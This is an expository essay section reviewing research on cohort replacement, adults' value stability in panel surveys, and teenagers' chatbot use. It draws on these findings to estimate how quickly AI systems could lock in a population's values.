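People do have other reasons to think for themselves. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* presents a model in which people benefit from being listened to as well as from being well informed. Listeners prefer original opinions because they learn nothing new from one copied from the crowd, and this preference can maintain a variety of opinions. This kind of reward could also encourage people to explore values, since they can get it without being proved right. It might weaken if people took their opinions from an AI that blended everyone's views and credited nobody.

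### New opinions without better ones

Jochim and Bornholdt (2026), in *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics*, show how new opinions can affect a population when no opinion is better than any other. In their main simulation, 2,500 people on a grid all start with the same opinion. When two neighbours meet, one adopts the other's opinion with a probability equal to the share of the whole population that holds it. People never return to an opinion they have given up. Each person gets an average of one chance to change per round, and once per round a random person switches to an opinion that nobody has ever held.

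The original opinion slowly loses supporters to many new opinions, each held by a few people. Eventually one of these gains enough supporters to spread quickly, almost everyone adopts it, and the process begins again. No consensus is permanent, although each would look locked in to anyone who saw it between two such shifts.

The winning opinion wins only because it is popular, so a harmful value could replace a good one as easily as the reverse. Each takeover also produces another near-consensus, so alternatives stay marginal much of the time. A steady supply of new opinions therefore prevents permanent lock-in in this model, but does not produce lasting diversity or moral progress.

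Jochim and Bornholdt compare these takeovers with historical records of political violence, though they caution that regimes have also changed without much violence. Violent events cluster in time in the Chinese and American records, but only weakly or not at all in the European ones. The comparison suggests that upheavals come in waves, but many other mechanisms could also explain this pattern.

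They also argue that it makes no mathematical difference whether a person changes their opinion or a newcomer with the new opinion replaces them. They think replacement may be the main process over long periods, since people tend to form their political views when young. But the two are equivalent only if the newcomer inherits the previous person's list of abandoned opinions.

Without that memory, newcomers would usually join the majority. If 90 per cent of the population hold an opinion, someone who has never held it adopts it in 90 per cent of meetings with its supporters. If only one person holds it, the figure is 0.04 per cent. Turnover could therefore make a dominant opinion last longer. Whether it does would depend on how well newcomers learn from elders, schools, written history or an AI why earlier generations gave up their views.

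## What do studies of real cohorts and of young people's use of AI show?

Most adults keep most of their views for years, which supports the assumption that a population's values change largely through newcomers. But small lasting changes among adults are common enough to matter over decades. Much less is known about where newcomers now get their values. Many teenagers use chatbots, mainly for information and schoolwork, but counts of users do not measure how many of their values come from AI.

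### Splitting a change into two parts

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults and 400 of them hold value A. Over ten years, 100 adults die, of whom 20 held A, and 100 young people reach adulthood, of whom 70 hold A. Among the 900 survivors, the number holding A rises from 380 to 410. In total, 480 adults now hold A, so their share has risen by 8 percentage points.

Cohort replacement accounts for 5 of these points, because the new adults include 50 more holders of A than the people who died. Change within persons accounts for the other 3, because 30 more of the stayers hold A than before. If a share d of the population is replaced, the general formula is

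total change = d × (newcomers' share − leavers' share) + (1 − d) × (change in the stayers' share).

The second part is a net figure. Perhaps 30 stayers took up A and none gave it up, or perhaps 130 took it up and 100 gave it up. Replacement can therefore account for most of a population's overall change even if many of its members change their minds.

Only a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, lets researchers directly observe changes within persons. Most surveys question a new sample each time, so researchers have to estimate the two parts from people's ages and birth years. This is difficult, as Vaisey (2023) describes in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, because people's views may depend on their age, on current events (period effects) or on when they grew up (cohort effects), but anyone's age follows from the survey year and their birth year. Researchers therefore have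 only two independent variables with which to estimate three effects.

If 70-year-olds are more religious than 30-year-olds, people may become more religious as they age, or each generation may be less religious than the last. Following one generation over time does not show which is true, because its members age while events around them also change. Separating the effects of age, generation and events therefore requires a further assumption, such as that ageing has a simple and regular effect.

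In 2016, Stephen Vaisey and Omar Lizardo separated cohort effects from period effects for many questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They found that cohort effects generally explained somewhat more of the change, but on every question some people also changed their answers over time.

### Do adults keep their values?

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey 2020) tests this more directly, using panels from the same survey. The people in each panel answered questions three times over four years, and all the panels ran between 2006 and 2014. The 183 items included views on abortion, race, gender and free speech, and habits such as going to church.

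The study compared two accounts of why people's answers change. In the active updating model, people revise their views and start from the revised view next time. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed tendency, and any departure from it is temporary or a mistake in answering.

If people update their views, their answer from two years before the third interview should predict their third answer better than the one from four years before. If their views are settled, both earlier answers should predict it equally well. Kiley and Vaisey measured the more recent answer's share of the predictive weight, which is 0.5 if views are settled and rises towards 1 with updating. For most items, it was between 0.5 and 0.6.

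Kiley and Vaisey estimate that, for most of the 183 items, less than 1 per cent of people made a lasting change over two years, and that the share was no higher than 5 per cent for any item. About 40 per cent of the items showed no evidence of updating.

One of their examples shows how they reached such figures. They had answers from 2,259 people on whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Between the first two interviews, 257 people changed their answer. If these changes were only temporary, about half of these people, or 129, should have given the new answer again in the third interview. 147 did, and the 18 additional people make up less than 1 per cent of the sample.

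This subtraction probably undercounts lasting changes, because some of the people who changed for good are also among the expected 129. Suppose that n people changed for good and that half of the others happened to repeat their new answer. Then

n + (257 − n)/2 = 147,

so n is 37, or 1.6 per cent of the sample. That is still a small share, but it amounts to 0.8 per cent a year. In the three-source model, adults who took their values from an amplifying AI at a rate of 1 per cent a year were enough to keep about 91 per cent of the population on one side. The assumption that adults never change is therefore better for predicting what one person will think next year than for predicting a population over a century.

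The importance of cohort replacement also depends on the issue. Support for both gay marriage and legal marijuana grew in the United States in these years. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage, while political leaders were also changing their positions on it. Support for legal marijuana grew mainly through cohort replacement.

### What the panels could have missed

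Kiley and Vaisey's method does not count two kinds of change as updating, and both matter for value lock-in. In the first, everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, which the method treats as a change in the average. In the second, everyone moves closer to the average but keeps their rank. An AI that drew a whole population towards one view could produce both patterns.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) also tested for these patterns in the same panels, treating each item in each panel as a separate case. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71 per cent of the 536 cases and the active updating model in 16 per cent. The rest were inconclusive.

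They then tried an even stricter model, in which nobody changes permanently and neither the average nor the spread of answers changes. It fitted 83 per cent of the cases acceptably and 53 per cent well, so there was little sign of people drifting together over any four-year period.

Only three items showed updating in all three panels: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun item is a useful check on the method because someone who buys a gun usually still has it two years later.

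Neither analysis shows that adults could resist a new influence. The panels ended in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT appeared, and Vaisey and Kiley caution that settled views may still change if circumstances change. They also note that their method can detect whether anyone is changing but can't measure how many people are.

### Longer studies find more change

In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) analysed 428 measures from six panels in five countries, all running longer than four years, and concluded that people change persistently as they move through life. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that a model in which each person drifts steadily in one direction fitted 297 of these measures best, while the settled dispositions model was the best fit for 112.

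But the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If everybody kept moving in the same direction at that rate, they would move 0.35 standard deviations in 50 years. If the attitude were normally distributed and the population started evenly split, support would rise from 50 to about 64 per cent. In practice people move in different directions, so much of the change cancels out.

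Edelmann and colleagues argue that the two sides of this debate mostly agree on the facts, and that the useful question is how much people change, not whether they do. They analysed 609 items from seven panels in Australia, Germany, Britain, Switzerland and the United States. For each item, they removed short-term fluctuations and measurement error, then divided the remaining variance into stable differences between people and lasting change within them.

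Change within persons accounted for a median of 9.4 per cent of this variance and at most 26 per cent. This share was especially low for religious identification, gender roles and civil liberties. It tended to be highest for questions about things that had themselves changed, such as people's finances or confidence in particular leaders.

The 9.4 per cent figure does not mean that people acquire the rest of their values in childhood. If someone changed religion at 40 and joined a panel at 45, the resulting difference between them and other people would count as stable. Edelmann and colleagues also found that the share due to change usually rose when they followed the same question for longer.

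On more than 80 per cent of the American items, lasting change accounted for a smaller share of the variance among college graduates than among other people. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that college may settle people's views instead of making them more open to new information. If so, influences on students could have unusually lasting effects. But people who go to college may already differ from others before they start.

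### Are the young more open to change?

Cohort replacement requires people to be impressionable when young and more settled later. Otherwise, everyone would respond to new events in much the same way, and generations would not keep their differences.

Kiley and Vaisey found some support for this. For several items, including political ideology and whether most people can be trusted, evidence of updating disappeared after age 30, which fits the "impressionable years" hypothesis that views harden after early adulthood. For others, such as how much the government should spend on health care, older people still changed their views, but less than younger people did, which fits a gradual decline in openness with age.

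However, age had no consistent effect on most items. Of the 108 that showed any updating, only 22 showed a difference between younger and older people at most of the age cut-offs that Kiley and Vaisey tried. Younger people updated more on 14 of these and older people on the other eight, including whether ageing parents should live with their children. Many people may not seriously consider that question until their own parents are old.

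The survey also excludes people under 18, so it cannot show how views form before then. Kiley and Vaisey think that by that age people had already settled their views on many of the items that showed no updating. This is plausible for views on race and gender, but a study of adults cannot confirm it.

Books provide a much longer record. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) examined 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999 to test whether an author's year of birth or a book's year of publication better explained changes in writing. Year of birth was the better explanation for 54.7 per cent of the variance that time explained. Authors changed during their careers, but the pace of change fell steeply with age.

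That is a small majority, and it leaves a large role for change during authors' careers. The percentage also excludes all differences between books that have nothing to do with time.

*Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* reports a similar result from more than 23,000 English-language books. It uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that divides a change in an average into separate contributions. Together, authors entering and leaving the field changed the topics of fiction more than individual authors' shifting interests did, and entries had almost twice the effect of exits.

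The earlier town example shows how entries and exits can contribute separately. The new adults made up a tenth of the population, and their share of A was 30 points above the town's original average, so they added 3 points. The people who died were 20 points below that average, so their deaths added 2 points. In the study of fiction, simulations suggested that the larger effect of entries came from differences in the length of authors' careers.

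Publishers choose which novelists to publish, so published novelists are not a random sample of their generation. A new cohort of authors may therefore differ from the previous one partly because publishers' preferences have changed. Topics are also different from values, since two novelists can write about marriage and disagree about it completely. The studies support the view that cohorts matter in general, but they are weak evidence about how quickly moral views change.

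### When an eminent scientist dies

Replacement may also matter because established people discourage others from entering a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this in the life sciences. Their title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths win because their opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with them.

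"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examines 452 scientists, from a pool of 12,935 elite life scientists, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61. An algorithm that groups articles by subject, without relying on citations or co-authorship, identified the small subfields in which each scientist had worked.

Azoulay and colleagues compared each subfield that lost an eminent scientist with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive, because a subfield might have been growing or shrinking regardless of the death. If the subfields would otherwise have followed similar paths, the death probably caused the difference that appeared after it.

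After the scientists died, their collaborators published less in the subfields and other scientists published more. In the working-paper version by Azoulay and colleagues, revised in 2018, articles by non-collaborators increased by 8.6 per cent on average. These additional articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

Most of the new contributors came from other fields, rather than being rivals from the same subfield, and drew on different earlier research. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists had used their control over funding or journals to keep outsiders away. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

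Fewer outsiders entered a subfield after a scientist's death if the scientist's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. There was also suggestive evidence that fewer entered where researchers worked in tightly connected groups or shared a narrow set of ideas.

The study shows that removing a dominant person can make room for others, but it is of limited use as a comparison with value lock-in. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings even to other sciences, such as particle physics, where research is organised differently. An 8.6 per cent rise in outsiders' articles is also a much smaller change than overthrowing a consensus. Scientists can test new claims against evidence, which people who disagree about values may be unable to do.

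The outsiders also differ from young people who have not yet formed a view. They were trained researchers who brought ideas from elsewhere, so they resemble the newcomers in Hendrickx and Martin's model, whose values do not depend on the existing members. If only the dead scientists' students had replaced them, the subfields might have changed much less.

### People change over decades, models over months

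Most examples in earlier sections used a turnover rate of 2 per cent a year. Births and deaths replace people more slowly than that in the United States. The National Center for Health Statistics recorded about 3.6 million births and 3.1 million deaths there in 2024, respectively about 1.1 and 0.9 per cent of a population of about 340 million.

At a turnover of 1 per cent a year, every change in the three-source model takes twice as long as at 2 per cent. With an AI frozen at A, for example, the population's distance from its end point would halve in about 99 years instead of 49. Immigration adds newcomers, but adult immigrants arrive with values they acquired elsewhere.

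AI models change much faster than the population does. The WildChat data, which cover about a year, include two switches to new versions of GPT-3.5 alone. Even if a developer took two years to replace a model, births and deaths would replace only about 2 per cent of the population in that time.

Demographic turnover is therefore a weak defence against the feedback loop of Qiu and colleagues. In their model, with 100 people, one AI and both trust values at 0.11, preventing lock-in required replacing about 17 per cent of people in each round. At 1 per cent a year, replacing that many would take about 19 years. If the AI learned from its users every year or two, births and deaths would hardly slow the growth of confidence.

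Users of a single chatbot may join and leave much faster, but those who switch to another may still be influenced by the first. The second chatbot may also have been trained on much of the same data.

Frequent new models do not necessarily bring new values, since a developer may train every version on the same principles. Release dates therefore show only how often an AI's values could change.

### What teenagers use chatbots for

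Chatbots are already a common source of information for American teenagers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds surveyed in autumn 2025 used chatbots. Just over half had used them for help with schoolwork, but only 12 per cent for emotional support or advice.

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media, found in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) that 72 per cent of teenagers had tried an AI companion, meaning a system they could talk to much as they would to a friend. About a third of those who used companions had chosen to discuss something important or serious with one instead of with a person.

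The surveys used different questions, so their figures are not directly comparable. Both suggest that personal conversations are less common than ordinary use, but that a substantial minority of teenagers have them. These personal conversations do not always involve moral advice. A teenager may ask whether to report a friend who cheated, which is a question of values, but may also just want help with anxiety before an exam.

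AI help with schoolwork can also convey values. A student who asks a chatbot to explain the causes of a war or summarise a novel may take in the chatbot's judgement of who was to blame. A survey would record this only as homework help. The share of teenagers who ask AI for advice could therefore underestimate how many learn values from it.

The 12 per cent in Pew's survey could also be too high an estimate of a, the probability that a newcomer in the three-source model gets a value from the AI. Someone who has asked a chatbot for advice once may have ignored the answer, or may have asked several friends and a parent as well. The survey figure therefore cannot be substituted directly for a.

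### Do children follow machines more readily than adults?

An experiment suggests that children sometimes conform to robots' answers. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues asked people to judge which of several lines matched another in length. The correct answer was usually obvious, but on some trials three small humanoid robots all gave the same wrong answer first.

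Children aged seven to nine answered 87 per cent of the questions correctly when they were alone and 75 per cent when robots were present. Of the wrong answers they gave with the robots present, 74 per cent matched the robots' answers. Adults conformed to a group of people but not to the robots.

This tests social pressure more than learning. As in the Jacobs–Campbell experiment, participants could check the group's answer by looking, and nothing important depended on their answers. Children may have given the robots' answer without believing it. A private conversation with a chatbot involves less group pressure, but it often concerns questions that a child cannot check.

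Moral advice from an AI can influence adults too. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked people whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for each side on different occasions, and people's judgements tended to follow whichever advice they read. Most participants nevertheless said they would have made the same judgement without it. If people underestimate an AI's influence on them, surveys that ask them about it will produce estimates that are too low.

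The best-known evidence of a lasting effect concerns factual beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a chatbot argue, in conversations with adults, against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

Two months is long enough to rule out a passing reaction, but far shorter than the decades over which a cohort holds its values. The chatbot also relied on evidence, which may be less persuasive when people disagree about what matters. The three experiments show that machines can influence children's answers, adults' moral judgements and, for some time, adults' factual beliefs, but not that a child who hears a moral view from an AI will still hold it as an adult.

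### The share of values that comes from AI

The three-source model requires the proportions of newcomers who acquire a value from an AI, from elders and through independent exploration. The surveys and experiments above do not measure any of these proportions. Without them, researchers cannot check whether a real population meets the condition for a small majority to grow, a(k − 1) > m, even if they could measure how strongly an AI favours the majority.

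The three sources are also hard to separate. A girl might hear from her mother that loyalty matters more than honesty, ask a chatbot about it, and then decide after a quarrel with a friend. Her mother might already have discussed the question with a chatbot. Asking the girl where she got her view would probably miss any influence the chatbot had through her mother.

The lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues also needs quantities that surveys of use do not measure, including how much people trust an AI's answer compared with their own experience, and how many newcomers an AI learns from before it influences them. That number could be especially small for children if they start using chatbots before developers collect much data from people their age.

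A panel study that began in childhood could provide some of the missing evidence. Every year, researchers could ask the same children, their parents and their friends about their values, and record what the children discussed with chatbots. If they also randomly varied the chatbots' answers or offered some families help in using them less, they could separate the AI's influence from differences between children who use it and those who do not. Such a study would need careful ethical limits and would take a long time. Some of the views that Kiley and Vaisey studied stopped changing only around age 30, and a child who is 12 in 2026 will turn 30 in 2044.
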